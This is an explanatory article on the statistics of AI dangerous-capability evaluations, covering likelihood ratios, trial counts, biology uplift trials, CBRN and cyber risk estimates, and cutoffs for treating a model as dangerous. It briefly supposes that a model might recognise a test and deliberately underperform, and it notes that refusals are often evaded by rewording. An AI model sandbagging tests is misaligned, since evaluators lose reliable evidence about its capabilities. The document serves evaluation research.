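*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the general formula. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure elicits the dangerous behaviour from a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. Then n independent failures to elicit the behaviour multiply the odds of danger by the likelihood ratio ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ. If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, one failure divides the odds by nine. If q₁ stays at 90% but q₀ is 85%, one failure cuts the odds by only a third.

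To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a reference model that they know has the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how far a model's failure on a test should lower the probability that it is dangerous. The measured q₁ may also be too high, because a new model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which the reference model has no reason to do.

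### How many failures rule out a capability

Suppose a model fails a task in every one of 60 independent attempts. If its true success rate were 5%, the probability of this would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 5%. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the exact upper bound after n failures and no successes as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The bound is 4.9% for 60 attempts and 1% for 300. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts comes close enough for most purposes.

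The probability that the model's success rate is below the 4.9% bound depends on the testers' prior, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Suppose the testers start with a 10% probability that the model can do the task 5% of the time, and otherwise assume it can't do it at all. Sixty failures have a likelihood ratio of 0.046, which lowers the probability that the model is dangerous to 0.5%. If a dangerous model would succeed only 1% of the time, the ratio is 0.55 and the probability falls only to 5.7%. With a cutoff of 2%, the model would be cleared in the first case but not the second.

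The 60 attempts must also be independent. If they consist of ten attempts at each of six tasks, and all ten always turn out the same way, the testers effectively have six trials, and the bound is 39%. With a mild correlation of 0.1 between attempts at the same task, the bound is about 7%. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each one based on the last reply. This is one trial, and counting it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when results on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of them.

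*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), turns this reasoning into a formal test. It asks when the evidence justifies claiming that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold p₀, such as 5%. The test is one-sided and puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. With a 5% threshold, 59 straight failures are enough to make that claim with 95% confidence. If the model succeeds once, testers need 93 attempts in all.

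Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once, because a developer that makes 20 separate claims of safety has 20 chances to be wrong. One of their methods, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of claims. With 20 capabilities, each needs 117 straight failures instead of 59. When they applied their tools to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning the developers had run too few trials to support the safety thresholds implied by their policy claims.

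Testers can save effort by checking the evidence after every attempt. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, and report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The testers choose a rate of success that would be dangerous, say 10%, and one that would be acceptable, say 1%. After each attempt they update the likelihood ratio between the two, and they stop once it favors either rate strongly enough. With error rates of 5% in both directions, 31 straight failures clear the model. One success cancels about 24 failures, and two successes within the first 19 attempts are enough to judge the model dangerous. Testers who instead stop whenever the results look good will clear too many dangerous models.

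A developer cannot practically run enough trials to rule out a very rare behaviour. Kaur works this out for prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a chatbot, comparing a model that gives such answers at some rate with one that gives them half as often. Kaur's example regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Under the rule for error costs, it can clear the model only if the test result has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less.

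| Rate of harmful answers in the worse model | Prompts needed, with no harmful answer | Factor by which a clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 915 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 1.03 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Such sets work well for common failures. If the worse model fails 1% of the time, it would be expected to give about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one would be reassuring. For rare failures, a run with no harmful answers is very weak evidence, and Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger test sets.

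### When a rare success is still affordable

A 1% success rate, which testers tend to read as a near-failure, may only mean that an attacker who can try again has to pay for about a hundred attempts. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all the runs divided by the number that succeeded. Many criminals could afford the cost per success in two of Irregular's own challenges. In one, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In the other, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

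Cost per success also helps with interpreting failures. Sixty failed runs at $3.81 each cost about $229. At 95% confidence, the success rate could still be as high as 4.9%, so the cost per success could be as low as $78. In general, testers who spend a given sum without a success can rule out, at the same confidence level, only a cost per success below about a third of that sum. Irregular therefore asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one they abandoned after $2.

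Cost is a poor guide when an attacker can't retry freely. A state-backed group attacking one well-defended target may get a single chance before the defenders notice, so its success rate per attempt matters more than cost. Cost suits hacking as a measure partly because software attacks need no physical logistics, whereas a person who fails in a biology laboratory loses time and materials as well as the money spent on computing.

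### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the trial that the 77 people had tried to forecast. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model a demanding virology procedure. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

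The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help people make partial progress. Those who had them did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the people with models reached the step.

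The trial found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence of no uplift because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If it had a 5% chance of a significant result when the models had no effect, the likelihood ratio of a non-significant result, for a doubling against no effect, is 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting the doubling would have given a ratio of about 0.1.

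After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. To see how far this should move a prior, one can compare the hypothesis that the models make no difference with the hypothesis that they double the success rate.

Success ratios multiply, so this calculation uses their logarithms and treats the estimate as roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. In natural logarithms, the 95% interval runs from −0.30 to 0.96, with its middle at 0.33. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.32. No uplift is 0, which is 1.03 standard deviations below the middle, and a doubling is 0.69, which is 1.12 above it. The height of a bell curve z standard deviations from its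 middle is proportional to e^(−z²/2), which gives 0.59 for no uplift and 0.53 for a doubling. The likelihood ratio of a doubling to no uplift is therefore 0.53/0.59, or about 0.9.

If the curve is centred on 1.42 instead of the middle of the interval, the ratio is 1.03. Either way, it is close to 1 because 1.42 is almost exactly the square root of 2, which is midway between no change and a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The trial therefore barely helps to choose between no change and a doubling. Hong and colleagues report two other ratios, for which the same method gives different answers.

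| Measure | Ratio of success rates, with 95% interval | Likelihood ratio, doubling against no uplift | A 10% prior for doubling becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task, pooled estimate | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 0.9 | 9% |
| Core tasks, pooled estimate | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 0.5 | 5% |
| Core tasks, observed results | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.35 | 4% |

The last row is closest to what the researchers set out to measure, but it is based on nine successes. The pooled figures use more data and depend more on the model. If a doubling counts as dangerous and the cutoff is 2%, all three figures are above the cutoff, so the decision is the same whichever one is used.

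The calculation allows only two possibilities, though the true ratio could be 1.4 or any other value. It also treats the pooled intervals as if they came from the data alone, but they came from a Bayesian analysis with its own prior. If that prior had much influence, the calculated ratios partly reflect it. The calculation also doesn't show whether a doubling on these tasks would count as "meaningful help" under a company's policy.

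The trial gives much stronger evidence about larger effects. By the same method, the typical-task estimate is about ten times less probable under a threefold uplift than under no uplift, and more than a hundred times less probable under a fourfold one. Zhang and colleagues found a roughly fourfold gain on written and computer tasks, so that gain evidently did not carry over fully to the laboratory.

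Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after the result. The median forecast had initially been a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. That seems reasonable, since the result ruled out large effects but not smaller ones. When the researchers asked them to imagine a later trial in which AI models made novices five times as successful, the median rose to 0.7%.

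Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image for analysis. More practised users with newer models might do better. A developer assessing a 2026 model can still use the trial, but mainly to inform its prior.

### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

Amazon took a different approach to a larger range of threats. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for imagined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. In each domain, one group used only the internet, another planned with the internet and then revised its plans with an unreleased AI model, and a third used the model from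 the start. Experts scored the plans without knowing which the model had helped to write.

The design distinguishes between help with writing a plan from scratch and help with improving an existing one. The team counted uplift as material if, for both kinds of help, the gain on the same measure was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10% of that measure's scale. Only one measure had to meet these criteria.

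| Domain | Material uplift | Share rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of success above historical benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | On one of two measures |
| Biological | No | 19% | No |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | No |

The historical benchmarks come from records of past plots and thefts. The gap between the second and third columns matters for anyone who sets a capability threshold by the quality of a model's answers. In the chemical domain, experts rated more than two-thirds of the model's instruction as expert-level, yet access to the model produced no material gain over access to the internet. In at least one domain, the two kinds of help produced significant changes in opposite directions.

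Amazon's decision rule guards mainly against false alarms. Its statistical tests initially assume that the model gives no help, so the Bonferroni correction makes it harder to declare uplift. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi initially assume that the capability is present, so the same correction makes it harder to declare a model safe. Amazon's requirement of a 10% gain also makes it harder to declare uplift. If the true gain on some measure were exactly 10%, the observed gain would fall short in about half of all studies, however large they were. The team also looked at many measures, any one of which could trigger a finding, and this makes a finding more likely. But with 35 to 49 people in each group and no published power calculation, it is hard to estimate the probability of a negative result if the model did help. Without that probability, nobody can calculate the likelihood ratio of the three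 negative results.

The choice of participants also limits what other companies can learn from the study. Amazon excluded anyone who had finished a relevant degree, reasoning that they already had much of the necessary knowledge. Anthropic's threshold covers science graduates, so a negative result among Amazon's participants is only indirect evidence about whether a model crosses it.

After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model further on examples of the problems it had found and updated its content filters. When Amazon repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The second result may make the model look safer than it is, because the new training was aimed at the same weaknesses that the test had exposed. Kaur makes a related point that when models learn to refuse particular phrasings of a harmful request, attackers can easily get round this by rewording it.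 Testing the model on new scenarios that the developers of the fix had not seen would give a better idea of how much of the danger had gone.

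## Estimating the harm from a missed capability in biology and cyber

Besides the probability that a model is dangerous, a developer needs to estimate the harm from missing a dangerous capability. That harm depends on people using the capability, so the developer needs to know how many people could attempt an attack, what share of them would try in a given year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Multiplying these four numbers gives the expected harm per year.

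Only the harm that safeguards would prevent counts towards b, so the developer has to work through the chain twice for a dangerous model, once without safeguards and once with them, and take the difference. The difference excludes attacks that would happen even if the model did not exist, and attacks by people who would switch to another company's model.

### A biology estimate built from six numbers

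Righetti, of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimated in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) the yearly harm from lone attackers or very small groups trying to start an epidemic, with and without help from a hypothetical future AI system. He assumed no safeguards. In a randomised trial, the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a known virus in a laboratory within three months would be 10 percentage points higher with the system's help. The system would also help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts would rate "satisfactory", or 7 out of 9.

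He divided possible attackers into three groups. The last two rows of the table multiply his central figures together, a step he carried out by simulation.

| | Laboratory biologists with a PhD | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Chance of success in the laboratory, now | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
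| The same, with the AI system | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Chance of also overcoming practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year, now | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, with the AI system | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| **Yearly chance of a successful release, now** | 0.6% | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| **The same, with the AI system** | 1.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

Righetti estimates that a release has a 20% chance of killing at least 10,000 people. Multiplying the sum of each of the last two rows by 20% gives a yearly chance of such an epidemic of about 0.16% now and 1.1% with the AI system. His simulation, which drew each number at random from its range 100,000 times, gave 0.15% and 1.05%. The sixth number is the death toll if an epidemic starts, which he put at about 2.5 million. His main result is that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

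The six numbers differ greatly in quality. The number of people is estimated from US degree statistics, scaled up to the world and then reduced to those who could afford the equipment. The death toll is estimated from the long record of natural epidemics, but no one has ever deliberately caused an epidemic in this way.

Laboratory success is harder to estimate. One earlier study put the chance of success at 0 to 5% for novices and 55 to 75% for highly skilled people, while a survey of forecasters implied about 1% for graduates and 11% for biologists. Much depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti assumes that roughly half give up each time the effort doubles, so that of those who put in a month, 32% last three months and 8% last a year. In the survey, graduates who would keep going for at least a year accounted for 63% of their group's expected successes. An AI system that helped only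 the most persistent people would add few successes, because there are so few of them. To raise the total much, it would have to help people who would otherwise have quit after three to six months.

For the practical obstacles, Righetti compared past terrorist plots, assassination attempts and large heists, which had success rates from 6% to 78%. He settles on 50% for novices in the text, but uses 26% in one table and 33% in another. Using 50% instead of 26% raises the AI system's estimated addition to the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1.0 to about 1.8 percentage points.

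The attempt rate is the least certain estimate. Past cases of people seeking biological weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year, but some forecasters gave answers thousands of times higher. Most of Righetti's ranges run from a tenth of his central figure to ten times it. He doubts that more research would narrow them much, though governments may hold records of plots that never became public.

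### How much of the increase a trial would measure

The trial in Righetti's first condition measures only whether graduates do better in the laboratory. If that were the only change, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to about 0.47%, a third of the full increase. The rest comes from his assumptions that biologists' success rate would also double, everyone else's would rise tenfold, and people without a biology PhD would become twice as likely to try because they would expect to succeed.

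The last assumption, a higher attempt rate, accounts for nearly half of the total increase. People may attempt more of what they think they can do, but nobody has measured the effect for this kind of attack, and one of Righetti's reviewers refused to raise the rate because doing so seemed too speculative. Leaving the rate unchanged would cut the added risk from about 1.0 percentage point to about 0.5 and lower the estimated harm from a miss.

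The trial would also be small, since Righetti specifies 100 participants. If half of them used the AI system and the true success rates were 11% with it and 1% without it, five or six people would succeed in the AI group and probably no more than one in the other. A few lucky or unlucky participants could change whether the system appeared to cross the threshold.

Righetti warned his reviewers about a further weakness of multiplying several probabilities. People tend to judge each step as if the average person were attempting it, but anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The 1% of graduates who could succeed in a laboratory are probably unusually able and determined, so they should also be better than average at overcoming practical obstacles. Forgetting this makes the estimate too low, so Righetti raised the novices' figure by hand.

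The calculation also leaves out a lot of possible harm because it excludes states, well-funded groups, and biological agents that don't spread from person to person. The harm from missing a dangerous biology model could therefore be larger than estimated, even if all six numbers are right.

### Medians where the formula needs means

The 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians, according to the caption of the chart that shows them, although Righetti calls them "expected" deaths, which normally means an average. The 2,000 also seems too low to be a mean, since 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, nearly twice as many. The 2.5 million is itself close to a mean, because a log-normal distribution with Righetti's 90% range for the death toll, 100,000 to 10 million, has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million.

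The cutoff formula compares average losses, so it requires the mean. In his notes for reviewers, Righetti gives an example of an attack with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The average is 1.05 million deaths (Righetti gives 1.4 million, apparently a slip), and the worst case contributes 1 million of them. Because half of the probability is on 10,000 deaths, a developer that used the median would ignore the outcome responsible for almost all the expected harm.

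Medians also can't be added or subtracted the way means can. The 12,000 extra deaths that Righetti reports are the difference between two medians, which is generally not the median of the increase and certainly not its mean.

His ranges allow a rough conversion between the median and the mean. In a log-normal distribution, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and a 90% range spans 3.29σ on the log scale.

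| | Median deaths a year | 90% range | σ | Mean ÷ median | Approximate mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2,000 | 146 to 35,000 | 1.67 | 4.0 | 8,000 |
| With the AI system | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 | 1.68 | 4.1 | 58,000 |

By this estimate, the AI system adds about 50,000 deaths a year, four times the published figure. The true mean could be higher or lower because the simulated results are only roughly log-normal. If the tail is heavier than log-normal, the mean could be much larger and very hard to estimate.

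### The reviewers and a larger survey

Six subject experts and five superforecasters checked Righetti's work in the spring of 2025. They read a draft of his reasoning, gave their own ranges for each of the six numbers, and then gave an overall estimate, which did not have to equal the product of those numbers. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own.

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic, now | With the AI system | Deaths a year, now | With the AI system |
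|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All 11 reviewers, median | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| The six experts, median | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The experts' row looks inconsistent because the chance of an epidemic triples while deaths rise by only 40%. This is probably because Righetti took the median of each column separately, so the two figures may come from different people. That is another reason not to subtract one median from another.

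The group medians are close to his, but this is weaker support than it seems. The reviewers could see his numbers, which he acknowledges may have anchored their answers. Individual reviewers also disagreed far more than the medians suggest. For some of the six numbers, one reviewer's whole 90% range lay above another's. Their uncertainty also grew along the chain, with the typical range covering a factor of about ten for the number of capable people, a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for deaths.

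A larger survey provides a more independent check on Righetti's estimates. Its participants had not seen them, although he used their answers for several of his numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters on the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

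The survey and Righetti's calculation measure slightly different things. The survey includes accidents and attacks by organised groups, which should make its figures higher, but its minimum death toll for an epidemic is ten times his. The survey question he found closest to his own scenario gave a rise from 0.3% to about 2%, while his calculation gave a rise from 0.15% to 1.05%. Both are roughly sevenfold increases.

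There are also reasons not to take the survey's conditional forecasts too literally. The median expert gave a 1.25% chance of an epidemic if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living virus, but 1.5% if AI did well on a written test, even though the laboratory ability is much closer to the harm. Most participants also expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. By the experts' forecast, the risk had therefore already risen fivefold. Yet the 77 people who made forecasts for the 2025 laboratory trial put the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same as the survey's baseline. The two groups were different people, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that forecasters may react more strongly to a hypothetical test score than to a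 real one.

The survey is most useful for estimating what safeguards would prevent. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90%.

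An AI developer can't credit its own safeguards with all of that 90%, because only governments can make screening compulsory. If screening is already in place, it prevents some of the attacks that the developer's filters would otherwise stop, so the filters prevent less harm and the cutoff should be higher. If it isn't, the filters have to stop attackers alone. The harm from a miss therefore depends on laws and defences outside the company, and can change even if the model stays the same.

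### An illustrative cutoff for biology

Righetti values each death at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice, so 12,000 extra deaths a year amount to about $105 billion. Suppose a false alarm means spending $1 billion a year on unneeded safeguards, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the safeguards cost the same when the model is dangerous and remove all the added harm, the cutoff is their cost divided by the harm they prevent, which is 1/105, or about 1%, so a developer should treat a model as dangerous if there is more than about a 1% chance that it gives the help Righetti describes.

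The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the added harm.

| Estimate of the added harm | Extra deaths a year | Value | Cutoff (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Righetti's range | 1,000 | $9 billion | 11% |
| Difference between the six experts' medians | 2,000 | $18 billion | 6% |
| Difference between all reviewers' medians | 6,000 | $53 billion | 1.9% |
| Difference between Righetti's medians | 12,000 | $105 billion | 1% |
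| Approximate difference between his means | 50,000 | $440 billion | 0.2% |
| High end of his range | 250,000 | $2.2 trillion | 0.05% |

Righetti rounds the range of added harm to between $10 billion and $1 trillion, which would put the cutoff between 10% and 0.1%. With or without this rounding, the cutoff changes by a factor of a hundred or more while everything else stays fixed. The row for the means follows the formula most closely, though it relies on the log-normal approximation. The two ends of the range are not candidates for the cutoff in the same sense, because each assumes the harm is known to be unusually small or large.

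Other choices matter too, though less. If the developer's safeguards stop only half of the added harm, every cutoff in the table doubles. Righetti's headline estimate uses the US value for a death, but the appendix lists lower values and marks one of them, $3 million, as preferred. At $3 million, the 1% cutoff becomes 2.8%. If a false alarm led the company to withhold the model altogether, at a cost of $20 billion a year, the cutoff would be 19%. Righetti similarly argues for targeted measures, such as filters, that don't affect most uses of the model.

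In his more severe scenario, AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses. The median rises to 52,000 deaths a year, and the added harm rises to about $440 billion, even before converting medians to means. The same $1 billion in precautions would then be worth taking at a probability of about 0.2%.

The 2025 laboratory trial shows how these cutoffs might work in practice. Four of the 77 participants with AI models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. If the models had added 10 percentage points to that rate, as in Righetti's threshold, a result this poor would have been about a hundred times less probable than if they had added nothing. The result therefore lowers a prior of 10% to about 0.11%. That is well below the 1% cutoff and below the 0.2% cutoff from the means, but above the 0.05% cutoff at the top of the range. A developer could have cleared the mid-2025 models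 on this threshold under most of the assumptions in the table. However, the participants were not the graduates in Righetti's definition, and their tasks were not identical to his, so the likelihood ratio is probably less extreme than a hundred to one.

### Nine models of cyber attack

Cyber attacks are common, so estimates of their harm can draw on a much larger record of past attacks. By one estimate, cybercrime already does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage a year. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a project led by the risk-management organisation SaferAI, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this record to build nine risk models, each for a different type of attack, from crude attacks by amateurs to operations by capable states.

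Each risk model has the same four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They estimated each factor for a world with little or no AI, mostly from threat reports and past cases, and then estimated how it would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.

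Linking the factors to scores is faster than Righetti's method, because a company can run a benchmark in a few days, whereas his threshold requires a three-month trial. But experts have to guess what a score means for real attacks. In a Delphi study, nine cybersecurity experts did this for one of the nine attack types by giving estimates, discussing their disagreements and then estimating again. For the full set of attack types, the researchers used language models to play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

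The risk models compare three levels of AI ability: negligible, the best available at the time, and "saturation", at which AI can reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. For seven of the nine attack types, the best available AI raised total expected damage above the level without AI. The estimates were significantly higher still at saturation. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more, and none of the four factors accounted for most of the increase.

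Small increases in each factor can combine into a large increase in harm. In an invented example, 1,000 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI raises every factor by 20%, the total rises to $207 million. A developer that measured only the success rate would see it rise from 5% to 6% and might conclude that little had changed.

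The human and simulated experts agreed closely on probabilities but not on quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage each would do. The simulated experts generally predicted less uplift and a lower total risk, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. They were also more certain, especially at high levels of AI ability. The human experts' answers varied more as the tasks got harder.

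The harm from a miss depends on what a model above the threshold could do. Such a model is likely to be very capable, and the simulated experts diverge most from the human experts on very capable models. A developer who relied on the simulated experts would arrive at a lower estimate of the harm and set a higher, less cautious cutoff. The range of estimates would also be too narrow to show how uncertain they were. Nobody has yet compared either group's estimates with what attackers later did, so it is not known which group is more accurate.

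Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and describe them as a starting point for criticism, but the direction of their results still shows what a developer would need to find out. Suppose existing cyber damage is $300 billion a year and a company's safeguards would cost $1 billion. If the safeguards prevented a 1% increase in damage, worth $3 billion, the cutoff would be 33%. If they prevented a 10% increase, it would be 3.3%. Cyber and biology could therefore end up with similar cutoffs, cyber because a model slightly worsens a large and constant problem, and biology because it slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe.

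Murray and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of attaching safeguards to a capability threshold without estimating the harm. A company that measures only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, so it can't show that they are sufficient. Without an estimate of the harm, it can't calculate b either.

### Linking the factors in a network

Righetti's six numbers and the four cyber factors are easy to multiply, but they are not independent. People who expect to succeed are more likely to try, and a successful attack may inspire others. Righetti adjusted some numbers by hand to allow for this and suggested that later work could link them formally. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing so with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probabilities for each depend on the variables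 that feed into it. Murray and colleagues also use this structure for their nine attack types.

The Berkeley researchers came to this approach after comparing the cyber thresholds that AI companies had published. They found that many were based only on benchmark scores or narrow scenarios and had little connection to evidence about real attacks. Microsoft's policy, for example, mentions "meaningful uplift" to attackers with low or medium skill but gives no number. A policy from Magic, a company that makes AI coding tools, comes closer to the factors in the chain. One of its conditions is that a model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding previously unknown flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten. An attacker with a fixed budget could then make ten times as many attempts, and an analyst could use that figure directly to calculate expected harm.

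Meta defines its thresholds by outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, and then lists the abilities that would make each one possible. This is closer to a harm estimate than a list of abilities alone, but it doesn't include how probable each outcome is or how much harm it would do.

A network can combine many kinds of evidence, including benchmark scores, tests by expert attackers and reports of real incidents. The evidence from incidents is changing quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month. They also describe a state-sponsored group that, later that year, left 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign to AI. The first case is evidence about how many people can attack, and the second about how many attacks a skilled group can carry out.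 Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with AI-assisted phishing, in which attackers use fake messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, but they do not propose a single threshold.

As a hypothetical example, a developer could use a network with three variables. The first is whether a model can run convincing phishing campaigns, which the developer considers 20% likely. The second is whether criminals adopt the model on a large scale. The probability is 60% if the model has the ability and no safeguards are in place, 25% if it has the ability and safeguards are in place, and 5% if it lacks the ability. The third is the damage, which is $10 billion a year if criminals adopt the model on a large scale and zero otherwise.

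If the model has the ability, expected damage is $6 billion without safeguards and $2.5 billion with them, so the safeguards would prevent $3.5 billion in damage. If they cost $1 billion, the cutoff is 1/3.5, or 29%, and at a probability of 20% the developer should not add them. Suppose investigators then report that criminals are using the model on a large scale. If such a report is 60% likely when the model has the ability and 5% likely when it doesn't, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it has the ability to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04), or 75%, and the developer should treat it as dangerous. The developer would also have to re-estimate the $3.5 billion, because safeguards may do less to stop criminals who already use the model than they would have done to keep them from starting.

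## Why rare extreme events make the expected harm unstable

The expected harm from a miss is an average over everything that could follow from releasing a dangerous model, including events worse than any on record. In the biology estimate, which assumes that deaths follow a log-normal distribution, the average number of deaths was about four times the median. If the true distribution has a heavier tail, a single event that has never happened can account for most of the average. The cutoff then depends on how likely the developer thinks that event is.

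### Power-law tails and their exponents

A quantity has a power-law tail if, at large sizes, the probability of exceeding a size x is roughly proportional to 1/x^α. The number α is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution. If every event kills at least 1,000 people, then

P(deaths > x) = (1,000/x)^α

If the exponent is 1, the probability of exceeding a given number of deaths falls to a tenth each time that number grows tenfold. The range from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths therefore adds as much to the average as the range from 10,000 to 100,000, and so does every tenfold range above it. If the exponent is below 1, each range adds more than the one before. Without an upper limit on deaths, the average is finite only if the exponent is above 1, because the additions then shrink fast enough.

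*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) illustrates the problem with the St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2 dollars with probability 1/2, 4 dollars with probability 1/4, 8 dollars with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay more than 20 dollars to play.

An epidemic cannot kill more people than there are, so its mean death toll is finite, but that mean still depends heavily on the exponent. Suppose that missing a dangerous model creates a 1% yearly chance of an event that safeguards would have prevented. The event kills between 1,000 and 8 billion people, with any larger result counted as 8 billion. The developer considers a false alarm as bad as 100 deaths a year. With a minimum m, a cap H and an exponent α, the mean is m plus the integral of (m/x)^α from m to H. This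 equals m(1 + ln(H/m)) when α is 1 and 2√(mH) − m when α is 0.5.

| Tail exponent | Median deaths per event | Mean deaths per event | Cost of a miss, in deaths a year | Cutoff (p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,600 | 3,000 | 30 | 77% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 17,000 | 170 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 4,000 | 5.7 million | 57,000 | 0.2% |

The typical event is similar in all three rows, but the mean in the last row is nearly 1,900 times the mean in the first. With an exponent of 0.5, about one event in 2,800 kills everyone, and these events account for half of the expected deaths.

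Averaging past events would usually give a poor estimate of this mean. With an exponent of 0.5, events that kill more than a billion people account for about 82% of the mean, but only one event in a thousand is that large. A record of 100 events has a 90% chance of containing no event that large, and its average would typically be a few hundred thousand deaths, compared with the true mean of 5.7 million. If a record did contain one, its average would be well above the true mean.

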